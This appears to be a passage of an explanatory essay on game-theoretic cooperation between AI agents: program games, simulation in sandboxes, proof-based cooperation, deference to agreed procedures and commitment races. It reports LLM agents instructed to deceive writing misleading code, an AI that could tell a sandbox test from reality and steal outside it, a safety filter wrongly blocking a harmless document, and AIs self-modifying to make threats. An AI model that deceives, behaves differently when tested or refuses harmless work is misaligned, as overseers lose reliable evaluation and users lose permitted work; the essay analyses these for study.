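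The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions. Selfish agents had to maximize their payoff. Cooperative agents had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents could mislead their opponent wherever it helped. A second model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs:

- Cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against their opponent's last program. They sometimes copied its logic and rarely tried to exploit it.
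- Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead a reader.
- Selfish agents mixed defense and exploitation, depending on the opponent.

The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types of agent did best against cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately.

In the first stage, many programs inspected the opponent's code during play, but far fewer did so in later stages. The agents still studied the opponent's code between stages, then wrote programs that responded to the opponent's moves. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and the agents settled on variants of tit for tat.

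That makes it hard to tell how much the visible code contributed. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without anyone reading any code, and it was surely in the models' training data. The study's second game, the Coin Game, is less familiar. Two players move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player earns 1 point for taking a coin of any color, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. The programs for this game mostly grew more complex from one stage to the next.

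The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where the agents had no well-known strategy to use, selfish agents took over from every starting point, even though agents could read each other's code.

### Strategies written in plain language

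If a language model will interpret the code anyway, players might as well write their strategies in ordinary prose. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested this with nine short documents. In each round, one player, the dictator, either shares an endowment of 60 equally or takes it all, and the recipient has no say. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, read both players' documents and worked out what the dictator's strategy required.

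Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less to a player the more that player already has. Sharing then lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Every strategy played every other strategy, and a copy of itself, in both roles.

| Strategy | Shares with | Took from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | anyone who would share with it | Selfish | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators that are not "overly generous" | everyone except Mirror, Conditional cooperator and itself | 59.0 |
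| Chivalry | anyone who would share with an unconditional cooperator | Coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | strategies with norms of reciprocity | Generous, Selfish | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | strategies that seem kind or cooperative | Selfish | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | strategies whose copies would share with each other | Selfish | 55.6 |
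| Intelligence | strategies that respond to the recipient in a non-trivial way | Generous, Selfish | 52.9 |
| Generous | everyone | nobody | 48.1 |
| Selfish | nobody | everyone | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies beat both unconditional ones. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous shared with everyone, but three of the conditional strategies took from it.

The ranking depends on which strategies take part and on the payoffs. Glass points out that no strategy can be best against all possible opponents, because somebody could always write an opponent that recognizes it and treats it badly. Conditional cooperation did well in Glass's simulated populations as long as the recipient gained more from a share than the dictator lost by giving it.

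The judge's readings were fairly reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. They disagreed only on borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous for the coalition. Fable 5's safety filters wrongly flagged one harmless strategy document as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight rounds, which another model had to decide.

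Agents can read each other correctly and still fail to cooperate. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators because their generosity rewards defectors. Chivalry protects unconditional cooperators and takes from anyone who exploits them. Both strategies are meant to support cooperation, and the judge interpreted both correctly, yet they took from each other. Better models wouldn't solve this, because the two strategies conflict over how to treat a third party.

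### A rule with two consistent answers

Mirror shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When two copies of Mirror meet, this rule doesn't determine what they do, because they follow it whether both share or both take.

In a similar situation, two FairBots cooperate, because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate and Löb's theorem implies that it will find one. No such theorem applies to a rule written in prose, so the judge has to choose between sharing and taking, and Opus 4.6 chose sharing. In one round, Mirror was the dictator and Universalizability the recipient. To apply Universalizability's rule, Opus had to work out whether copies of Mirror would share with each other. It reasoned that they would, because Mirror resembles tit for tat and nothing in its rule favors taking.

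Glass thinks whoever wrote such a strategy would probably want this, but acknowledges that logic doesn't require it. Cooperation in this case came from the judge's disposition, not from the strategy.

A single judge interpreted both documents in the tournament, which limits what the results show about mutual simulation. If each agent relied on its own model and the two models resolved the loop differently, one agent could share while the other took. The agents can avoid this by agreeing on a judge in advance, but then they are already deferring to a common procedure.

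The documents were also binding, because a strategy in this game is its text and an agent can't publish one rule and follow another. Glass suggests that models which defect against an opponent they can't read, as most did in CoopEval, might cooperate once they can read its policy. The tournament doesn't test this directly, because the judge was told to carry out the strategies and didn't choose its own.

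### When simulation builds trust

Simulation may take time or money, so an agent has to decide whether it is worth the expense. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has \$100,000 and considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of \$50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to steal everything. The payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first, are:

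| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks out, so both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay \$7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and see what it will do. She can't simply simulate every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could then save the fee by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. In the new equilibrium, both therefore randomize:

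1. Let $t$ be the probability that Alice trusts Bobble without simulating. Otherwise, she simulates and trusts Bobble only if the AI cooperates. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and $150t$ by defecting. It is willing to randomize only if these are equal, so $t = 1/6$.
2. Let $d$ be the probability that Bobble defects. Compared with blind trust, simulating saves Alice a loss of 100 with probability $d$ and costs her 7. She is willing to randomize only if $100d = 7$, so $d = 7\%$.

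Alice simulates five times out of six. On average she gains \$16,250 and Bobble gains \$25,000, so both do better than when she walks out.

A lower fee would make Bobble more honest, but it wouldn't make Alice simulate more often, because $t$ depends only on Bobble's payoffs. At a fee of \$3,500, Bobble would defect 3.5% of the time. If the fee were above \$20,000, Alice would do better to walk out.

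Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. But in the example, the old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out, also remains, so the players are not guaranteed to reach the better one.

### When simulation does harm

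Simulation can also destroy cooperation that depends on a secret. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them then puts their share in an account with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means prison. Without simulation, they don't try, and the business goes ahead. But if the would-be thief can easily simulate the owner of the account, they can predict the password. The owner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

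In games like the slot game, simulating an opponent can hurt the player who does it. An agent that always simulates its opponent and plays the best reply will yield to a program that always insists. The agent might have done better if it couldn't predict its opponent.

### Unpredictable randomness

These results assume that the simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any random choice. If an agent draws its random numbers from a source that nobody can predict, a simulation reveals only the probabilities of its actions. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can remove the benefit of simulation entirely.

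Their trust game has slightly different payoffs. Alice and Bob each gain 20 if Bob's robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Suppose Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. The same reasoning lets him go lower, until trusting the robot is worth nothing to her. If the robot cooperates with probability $p$, that happens when

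$$20p - 100(1-p) = 0,$$

or $p = 5/6$. At that point Alice can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't simulate. The players are back in the original game, and she walks out.

The result changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust gives each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses 25 if it defects. Alice now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob wants her full trust, so he has a reason to make the robot cooperate that often but no more. Alice's expected gain from such a robot is about 6, which can cover a simulation that lowers her payoff only slightly. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob occasionally submits a robot that always defects, and Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating.

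Unpredictable randomness also solves the password problem. If the account owner generates the password at random, a thief who runs a simulation learns only that it is random, and the transaction can go ahead.

### Simulations that the agent can recognize

Simulation gives Alice useful information only if Bobble's AI can't tell the sandbox from reality. If it can, Bobble will instruct it to cooperate in the sandbox and steal the money outside, so Alice will see cooperation whatever Bobble intends.

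This problem doesn't arise in a program game. But an agent that manages savings receives account histories, market prices and replies from other systems, and a sandbox has to imitate all of them convincingly. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that this may become harder as situations grow more complicated and agents more capable. Frontier models already often identify their situation as a possible test.

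Alice also has to know that the AI she simulates is the one she will deal with. Bobble could give her false source code or change the code after sharing it. Even an honest company may not want to share its code, because doing so could reveal trade secrets.

### Proofs about an opponent

A proof about an agent's code would work even if the agent could recognize when it was being simulated, because the proof covers what the agent does in reality. But agents may not be able to find such proofs. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to verify arbitrary programs written by an adversary, and notes that proof-based cooperation has worked only for agents written in a purpose-built logical language.

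Recent progress in machine-checked proof improves the outlook for short programs. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and theorem statements for their work on open-source game theory, but AI agents built on Claude Opus and Claude Fable wrote most of the proofs. The project produced about 159,000 lines of Lean in roughly two months, and nobody has to trust the agents because Lean checks every theorem. This shows that AI can do much of the laborious work of proving things about programs. But these programs are written in a small language that the researchers designed for the purpose, with a built-in operation for searching for proofs, and it would be much harder to prove things about a stranger's Python code.

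On the other hand, agents that want to cooperate don't need to analyze every possible adversary. A FairBot defects if it finds no proof, so an opponent gains nothing by making its code impossible to understand. An owner who wants cooperation has a reason to write a short, clear program and to help with the proof, for example by supplying one that shows the program cooperates under certain conditions. The other agent then only has to check the proof, which is far easier than finding it. The drawback is that a FairBot also treats an honest agent with messy code as a defector.

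The progress on short programs does little to make proofs about large neural networks feasible. A network's behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training, not on written rules. Anyone with the weights can simulate the network on a particular input, but a proof would have to cover every input it might receive in the real interaction.

A network could instead write a short program and let the program act for it, as the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments did. The other agent would then need a proof only about the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't try to verify their agents' code, and they leave open whether code written by language models can be verified. Even if it can, the proof doesn't show that the network will let the program make the decision, so the other agent needs separate assurance that the network can't override it.

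## Deferring to an agreed procedure before its output is known

A short program that acts for an agent can pass the decision to another computation instead of working it out itself, and the other agent's program can pass its decision to the same computation. Each program then only has to establish that both will use the result, without having to predict it.

### Two programs that hand over control

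*AI cooperation in practice*, posted on LessWrong by August 2010, describes an early form of the proof-based cooperation that Barasz and colleagues later developed. Two programs can read each other's source code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that both will return the same output. Its author, cousin_it, tentatively argues from Löb's theorem that both programs cooperate.

In the discussion of *AI cooperation in practice*, a commenter replaced the fixed action "cooperate" with two procedures, Foo and Bar. A's program and B's program both search for a proof that A outputs whatever Foo outputs and B outputs whatever Bar outputs. If A's program finds a proof, it runs Foo and returns the result. If B's program finds one, it does the same with Bar. Foo and Bar can be any procedures that are sure to halt, for instance because they have a time limit. In the slot game, Foo and Bar could both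 run the program that reads the warehouse log and names a company. Foo would then return A's part of the answer ("insist" or "yield"), and Bar would return B's.

The argument that the programs succeed has the same form as the one for two FairBots. If the claim has a proof, both programs find it, and A's runs Foo while B's runs Bar, so the claim is true. This implication follows from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the axioms prove the claim, and both programs hand over control.

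This argument does not depend on what Foo and Bar output. They could be simulations that take an hour to run and that neither program can prove anything interesting about. The commenter says the agents can "surrender control over their output to procedures they don't fully understand". The proof covers only the handover of control, so somebody still has to judge beforehand whether the results are likely to be good.

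The programs also have to try the same procedure first. Suppose R and Q are two procedures with different outputs, and A's program tries R before Q while B's tries Q before R. A proof that both will use R would have to show that B's program doesn't find a proof for Q first. That would require the axioms to prove their own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same problem arises for Q, so both searches fail and each program falls back on its default action.

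Searching for proofs also takes a lot of computation. In the discussion, cousin_it guessed that a proof of cooperation might have a length of 10,000, which would mean trying about $2^{10000}$ candidates. Another commenter estimated that a home computer could search all proofs up to a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500. A third suggested that the programs exchange proofs instead of searching for them. This suits Foo and Bar well because the proof is about the few lines of code that hand over control, so it can stay short even if Foo and Bar take a long time to run.

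### The argument for deference

Foo and Bar still require each agent to know something about the other's code. Later forum discussions focus instead on the shared computation, called a "contract", or an "adjudicator" if it is itself an agent that can examine the circumstances and reason about them. Both are arbitration procedures, and agents defer to one when the influence they give it over their actions doesn't depend on what it outputs.

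The argument that this makes coordination easier has four premises:

- **Simplicity.** The procedure can be much simpler than the agents, so both can know it well while knowing little about each other.
- **Sameness.** Its output depends on the computation and its input, not on who runs it or why.
- **Timing.** The agents grant it influence before they know the output, so they judge the procedure and not the answer.
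- **Narrowness.** It governs one matter and leaves the agents free in everything else.

If all four hold, A has to estimate how well the procedure will serve it and whether B will follow the procedure too, instead of predicting an agent that is trying to predict A. These are separate questions, since B might follow a procedure that serves A poorly or fail to follow one that would serve A well.

### Acceptance and obedience

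Let $s$ be the situation, such as this morning's warehouse log. A procedure $R$ maps each situation to a joint action, $R(s) = (R_A(s), R_B(s))$, with one part for each agent. Let $d_A$ be the payoff A expects if the agents don't adopt $R$. A has reason to *accept* the procedure if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_A(R(s))\big] \ge d_A.$$

The expectation covers both the situation, which A may not know yet, and the output of $R$, which A may not have worked out even if it knows the situation.

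Once the output is known, A has reason to *obey* if no other action would serve it better, assuming that B obeys:

$$u_A\big(R_A(s), R_B(s)\big) \ge u_A\big(a, R_B(s)\big) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

An agent decides whether to accept the procedure based on its average payoff over the possible outputs, but both agents must then obey the actual output, $R(s)$. If both have reason to obey, $R(s)$ is a Nash equilibrium. The acceptance condition assumes that both agents obey, because A gets the payoff from $R(s)$ only if they do.

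In the slot game, suppose $R$ always assigns the nine o'clock slot to exactly one company, and each agent believes its company has an even chance of getting it. Each agent's expected payoff is then 2 from the procedure, compared with 1 in the mixed equilibrium, so both accept. Whichever company gets the slot, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so neither agent gains by disobeying, even though the loser would have preferred the other outcome.

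In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a procedure that outputs "both cooperate" gives each agent a payoff of 2 instead of 1, so both have reason to accept it, but each would still gain 1 by disobeying. Because defection is the dominant action, the only output both agents would willingly obey is mutual defection, which they could reach without a procedure.

So the agents need a commitment device that imposes an expected penalty of more than 1 for disobedience. If only a quarter of breaches are detected, the penalty itself has to be more than 4. The Foo and Bar programs need no penalty, because a submitted program returns Foo's output whether or not its owner likes it.

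In a prisoner's dilemma this simple, everyone knows in advance that a good procedure will output "cooperate", so deferring to one adds nothing to a plain promise. Deference is more useful when the agents can't tell beforehand what cooperation will involve. Suppose the two delivery companies agree to warn each other about road closures for a year. A list of promised acts will have gaps. For example, it might not say whether A has to pass on a rumor, or report a closure that will probably end before B's truck gets there. Each side will have many small chances to exploit such gaps.

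A can instead offer to follow a particular person's advice on such questions if B will do so too. The adviser should be someone both sides consider honest, neutral and competent. If a way to cheat turns up that neither company foresaw, such a person will advise against it. The adviser settles what counts as cheating, but either company could still gain by cheating, so they need a commitment device here as well.

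### Knowing the procedure

A program that assigns a loading slot can fit on one page, while each agent may be a neural network with billions of weights. Agent A can therefore plausibly understand the program better than it can understand B, or even itself. If a third agent joins, A only has to consider whether that agent will also follow the program, and has no new procedure to study.

However, short code can have consequences that are hard to foresee. But A needs only an estimate of its average payoff, and it can get one from general properties of the program. For example, A can check that swapping the two companies' names in the log always swaps the answer. If A also thinks it is equally likely to be in either company's position, its chance of getting the slot is 1/2, no matter how the program uses the log.

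The agents don't have to agree on the odds. If $q$ is A's estimate of its chance of getting the slot, A expects

$$3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q.$$

An agent that gives itself only a 40% chance still expects 1.8. Two such agents can therefore both accept the same procedure, although their estimates can't both be right.

The same formula shows that both agents can have reason to accept an unfair procedure. A does better than in the mixed equilibrium for any $q$ above zero. With $q = 0.1$, both agents still gain, but A expects 1.2 and B expects 2.8. Each agent would prefer a procedure that favors it, so they may instead conflict over which procedure to use.

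A simple procedure is also easy to manipulate. Suppose it gives priority to loads that will spoil, and each company reports what its truck carries. A false report could raise a company's payoff from 1 to 3, so both companies will soon claim to carry fruit every morning, making the reports useless. To prevent this, the procedure has to use inputs that the agents can't easily falsify, such as the warehouse's temperature readings.

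An adjudicator could deal with some of these tricks by comparing a company's claim with its past deliveries, asking for evidence and handling cases that no written rule covers. It wouldn't need a detailed model of either agent, just as a judge doesn't need to know everything about the people in court. It could also keep learning and eventually become more capable than the agents were when they set it up. But the more capable it is, the weaker the argument from simplicity becomes. If the adjudicator is a large neural network, A may understand it no better than A understands B.

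### Getting the same output

A program's output on a given log doesn't depend on which agent runs it. If A and B run the same program on the same log, A learns what B's copy outputs by running its own, without having to message B or model how B thinks.

In practice, the two copies may differ. One agent might download the log two minutes before the other, or the program might use random numbers that the agents don't share. Suppose the copies disagree with probability $\delta$. Half of the time when they disagree, each copy assigns the slot to its own agent's company, so both agents insist and get 0. In the other half, both yield and get 1. Each agent's expected payoff is then

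$$2(1-\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta = 2 - 1.5\delta,$$

which is above 1 as long as $\delta$ is less than 2/3.

Obedience fails at a lower error rate. An agent whose copy assigns the slot to the other company gets 1 by yielding. If it insists, it gets 3 when the copies disagree and 0 when they agree, so it expects $3\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability that they disagree. Insisting is better once $\delta$ is above 1/3, so the agents can tolerate errors in this game only up to that rate.

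Disagreement is a greater risk when the procedure is "do what this person would advise" and the agents can't ask the person. Each has to work out the advice for itself, and their models of the adviser may differ. If they can't talk beforehand, they also have to choose the same adviser independently. Their best chance is to pick someone who stands out to both, a choice game theorists call a *Schelling point*. Two followers of the same religion might choose its central figure. Agents with different religions might follow the compromise they think their two central figures would have reached, but then each has to predict the outcome of a hypothetical negotiation.

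The agents can avoid these differences by having one party run the procedure and publish the result, but they then have to trust that party to run it correctly.

### Accepting in time

The expected payoff of 2 in the slot game depends on neither agent knowing the program's answer when they accept the procedure. Suppose agent A secretly runs the program first. If the answer is B, agent A expects only 1 from accepting, which is no better than the mixed equilibrium, so it has reason to look for a different procedure. If the answer is A, agent A will be eager to accept.

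B should therefore be suspicious when A proposes a procedure. Let $r$ be the probability that A has already run it. If A has, it proposes the procedure only when the answer favors A. Otherwise, it proposes the procedure regardless. The probability that a proposed procedure will favor B is then

$$\frac{(1-r)/2}{1-r/2} = \frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 1/2$, this is 1/3, and B's expected payoff from accepting falls from 2 to about 1.67. If A always looks first, B's chance of getting the slot is zero.

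Logical uncertainty alone is a fragile safeguard because it depends on how much computing power each agent has. A computation that would take B a week may take A an hour. The agents are safer if the procedure needs an input that doesn't exist yet, such as a future version of the warehouse log. They could also each choose a random string independently and combine the strings, as players can do to get shared randomness in a program game.

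It isn't always enough to accept before running the procedure. Sometimes the agents have to accept before they know their own situation. Suppose that one truck carries fruit and the other carries hardware, and each company has the fruit half the time. The nine o'clock slot is worth 5 to the company with the fruit and 2 to the other, while a later slot is worth 1 to either. The agents could use a coin flip or a rule that fruit goes first:

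| Procedure | Company with fruit expects | Company with hardware expects | Average over both loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Fruit goes first | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Both companies prefer the rule before they know their loads, but on a morning when A knows that it has hardware, it prefers the coin flip. The companies can solve this by agreeing in advance to use the rule for a whole season. An updateless agent would accept the rule even that morning, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before it knew its load.

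This reasoning suggests a way to find a procedure. Each agent sets aside what it knows about itself until it no longer knows whether it is A or B, and then asks which rule it would want both to follow. Since the agents are now considering the same question, they may arrive at the same answer, but only if they set aside the same facts and have similar expectations about the rest. The LessWrong discussion *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that choosing policies updatelessly is the best way to use existing coordination but doesn't establish it, especially between agents that had never thought about each other.

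### Keeping to a narrow matter

If a procedure decides only who gets the nine o'clock slot, A can lose at most the difference between 3 and 1. The procedure needs information only about the slot, which helps keep it simple and lets A keep its other plans, trade secrets and goals private.

The drawback is that the dispute can spread to matters the procedure doesn't govern. If A loses the nine o'clock slot, it might reserve every other morning slot or leave its truck in front of the gate. Either would hurt B without technically disobeying the output. A broader procedure could prohibit such tactics, but it would need more information about the companies, and its mistakes would do more harm.

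Agents can also limit their risk by checking the procedure's general properties. A might accept only a program that always outputs "insist" or "yield", and never, for example, an order to sell the truck. This check is compatible with deference because it doesn't depend on which company wins. A can also make its deference conditional on B's.

A can't add the condition "unless the answer is bad for me". If both agents added it, whichever company lost would reject the answer. Since one company always loses, the procedure would never settle anything.

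### Promises, recommendations and mergers

Deferring differs from promising a particular act. An agent that promises to yield gives up the slot in advance, and two agents that both commit to insisting on taking it clash. When two agents defer, they make the same commitment, to follow $R$, and it leads them to different, compatible actions.

Deference is also easy to confuse with following a recommendation. Suppose that a trusted source draws a joint action at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no agent can gain by departing from its recommendation while the others follow theirs. If $\pi(a,b)$ is the probability that the source recommends $a$ to A and $b$ to B, the condition for A is

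$$\sum_b \pi(a,b)\,\big[u_A(a,b) - u_A(a',b)\big] \ge 0$$

for every action $a$ that A might receive and every alternative $a'$. The condition for B is similar.

Flipping a fair coin to decide who insists is a correlated equilibrium of the slot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because no agent would follow a recommendation to cooperate.

An agent in a correlated equilibrium makes no commitment. It hears the recommendation, reconsiders its options and finds that it can't do better than follow it. An agent that defers gives the procedure influence over its action before hearing the recommendation. This difference doesn't affect behavior when following the recommendation is in each agent's interest anyway, but it does when a good outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium.

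The usual version of chicken illustrates this. Change the slot game so that each agent gets 2.5 if both yield, and leave the other payoffs as they are:

- A public coin flip that decides who insists still gives each agent an expected payoff of 2.
- A source that gives private recommendations can do better. Half the time, it recommends that both yield, and a quarter of the time each, it recommends that only A or only B insist. An agent that receives "yield" then thinks the other will also yield with probability 2/3. It expects 2 whether it yields or insists, so it has no reason to disobey. Each agent's overall expected payoff is 2.25.
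- A procedure that always outputs "both yield" gives each agent 2.5, but each could get 3 by insisting. The agents need a commitment device to make it work.

Private recommendations work in this example because an agent that receives "yield" doesn't know whether the other agent received it too. That uncertainty disappears if both agents can run the procedure and see the whole output. An arbitration procedure that is open enough for agents to check can therefore be harder for them to obey.

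Merging goes much further than deference. Two agents could build a successor that pursues some combination of their goals, hand over everything they control to it and shut down, so that neither would be left to disobey. But they would have to agree on the successor's goals, and each would have to verify that the other had handed everything over. Agents that defer continue to exist with their own goals, and the procedure doesn't have to share either agent's values. If the procedure came to govern everything they did, however, deference would differ little from a merger.

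### Whether the other agent will follow

Even if A understands the procedure well, B may be a large neural network that nobody understands. A might turn down other opportunities for the sake of the agreement and then find that B ignores it. If A has to fully analyze B to rule this out, deference loses its main advantage over mutual simulation.

Defenders of deference reply that the procedure's output doesn't depend on which agent runs it. Even if B proposed $R$ for selfish reasons, A can study $R$ and form its own view of what $R$ will do. This is true, although B's reasons for proposing $R$ may be evidence about which company $R$ favors. But the objection was about B's actions, and a fact about $R$'s output doesn't establish that B will carry that output out.

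The defenders also argue that A shouldn't try to predict this particular B, because the procedure itself can take into account how commonly agents of B's kind follow it. It could work like an *assurance contract*, an agreement that takes effect only if enough parties join. A then needs to estimate only what proportion of such agents follow the procedure, which is easier than predicting what one of them will do.

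How high that proportion has to be depends on the game. In the slot game, let $f$ be the probability that B follows the procedure, and suppose that B always insists if it doesn't. When the procedure assigns the slot to B, A yields and gets 1. When it assigns the slot to A, A insists and expects $3f$. With even odds, A expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3f,$$

which is at least 1 if $f$ is at least 1/3. A therefore needs only modest confidence in B. It can get that confidence from B's incentives, because a B that expects A to insist does better by yielding. The remaining danger is that B commits to insisting whatever the procedure outputs.

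In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that follows an instruction to cooperate expects $2f$, compared with 1 from mutual defection, so $f$ must be at least 1/2 for obeying to do as well. That threshold isn't much higher than before, but B now has an incentive to disobey, since it gains 1 by defecting. A procedure that ordered cooperation whenever most agents were known to obey would give each of them a reason to stop obeying.

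The reply therefore largely succeeds in games like the slot game, where A needs to know little about B except that B prefers a later slot to none. It fails in the prisoner's dilemma unless something else makes B obey. A still doesn't have to understand all of B if a short program that B can't override controls the relevant action, as in the Foo and Bar construction.

A can also correct its estimates of what the procedure will output and whether B will obey, because it observes both each time the agents use the procedure. Under mutual simulation, by contrast, A may have to predict how B would respond to a policy that A then decides against. A never learns whether that prediction was right, so a mistake can persist indefinitely. Deference can fail in a similar way at the start. If A wrongly believes that B would ignore every procedure, and so never agrees to one, it won't discover its mistake.

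## Commitment races and the choice of procedure

Two agents must agree on a procedure before they can defer to it, and each does better under some procedures than under others. An agent that can make binding commitments may therefore try to fix the choice before the other agent can influence it.

### The commitment races problem

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever it expects resisting to turn out worse, even if the other side created the threat on purpose. It also makes threats whenever it expects them to work. Each agent therefore gains by committing first, as A does in the slot game when it shows B that it has committed to insisting.

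Which agent commits "first" in a commitment race depends on how much each has learned about the other when it decides, not on clock time, so an agent can lose merely by thinking about its opponent. Suppose that on Friday B will bind itself to insist. A decides on Monday, but it has already worked out what B will do, so its best reply is to yield. B wins the race even though it acts four days later, because A took B's commitment into account and B ignored A's.

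This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought much. As Kokotajlo points out, they would do better as a group if they all learned more about the world and each other first, but each gains by committing while it knows little. If two agents commit without knowing about each other, they can lock in the worst outcome, as when both insist on the same slot.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might be more prone to commitment races than people. An AI could make a lifelong commitment by changing its own code, and others might find that commitment easier to believe than a person's. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to study them.

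### Two fair rules that clash

A commitment to be fair can cause the same trouble. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution* would give, while the other defines it by the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. When they meet many years later, they end up at war.

Both solutions are rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

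Suppose A and B have to share a loading door for a day. A could use the whole day, and its payoff is the fraction $u$ of the day that it gets. B unloads twice as fast, so half a day is enough to give it its full payoff of 1. If they can't agree, both get 0. When A gets $u$, the most B can get is

$$v(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \le 1/2, \\ 2(1-u) & \text{if } u > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

The product $u \cdot v(u)$ rises until $u = 1/2$ and then falls, so the Nash solution gives each company half the day. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires equal payoffs, because each company could get at most 1, so $u = 2(1-u)$, which gives $u = 2/3$.

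| Rule | A's share of the day | B's share of the day | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

There is a reasonable case for each rule. If B were as slow as A, both rules would give each company half the day. The Nash solution lets B keep its half when it speeds up, so B gets the whole benefit of working faster. Kalai–Smorodinsky has B give up some of the time it no longer needs, so both companies benefit. Neither agent has to be greedy to prefer the rule that favors it. But if A insists on two thirds of the day and B on half, their demands add up to 7/6 of a day.

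They could choose a rule at random. If they use the Nash solution with probability $w$ and Kalai–Smorodinsky otherwise, A expects $2/3 - w/6$ and B expects $2/3 + w/3$. B wants a high $w$ and A wants a low one, so they now have to bargain over $w$. Applying the two rules to the choice of $w$ doesn't settle it either, because the Nash solution gives $w = 1$ and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives $w = 4/7$. When agents know what each procedure will output, choosing a procedure amounts to choosing an outcome.

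### What ignorance of the output removes

Supporters of deference argue that it avoids the race because both agents commit to the same procedure before either knows which of them the procedure will favor.

In the door example, suppose the companies choose one rule for a whole season, and each expects to have the faster crew on half the days. Each then expects an average payoff of $(0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$ under the Nash solution and 0.67 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Both prefer the Nash solution, and neither would gain by committing early. But if A learns that it will have the slower crew all season, it will prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky.

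The conflict also returns if one agent can predict the output better than the other. Suppose A correctly predicts which company a procedure will name in the slot game with probability $q$, while B can only guess. If A proposes only procedures that it predicts will favor it, A's expected payoff is $1 + 2q$ and B's is $3 - 2q$. With $q = 0.8$, A expects 2.6 and B expects 1.4. B still does better than the 1 it would get in the mixed equilibrium, but it has good reason to hold out for a different procedure.

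A can gain a similar advantage by searching for a procedure that favors it. Suppose there are ten equally sensible programs, each with an even and independent chance of naming either company. If A secretly runs all ten, the probability that at least one favors it is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or about 99.9%. B is therefore safer with a procedure that was standard before the dispute arose than with one that A selected. Requiring an input that doesn't exist yet would also stop A from running the programs early, though A might still be better than B at forecasting that input.

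### Racing to refuse a procedure

Critics object that even if nobody can predict the procedure's output, deference avoids a race only if both agents are already willing to make symmetric commitments. The agents could instead race over whether to accept such commitments at all.

In the slot game, suppose each agent can either offer to follow a fair procedure or commit to insisting before it learns what the other has done. An agent that offers the procedure yields if it finds that the other has already committed. The payoffs are then:

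| | B offers the procedure | B commits to insisting |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers the procedure** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A commits to insisting** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

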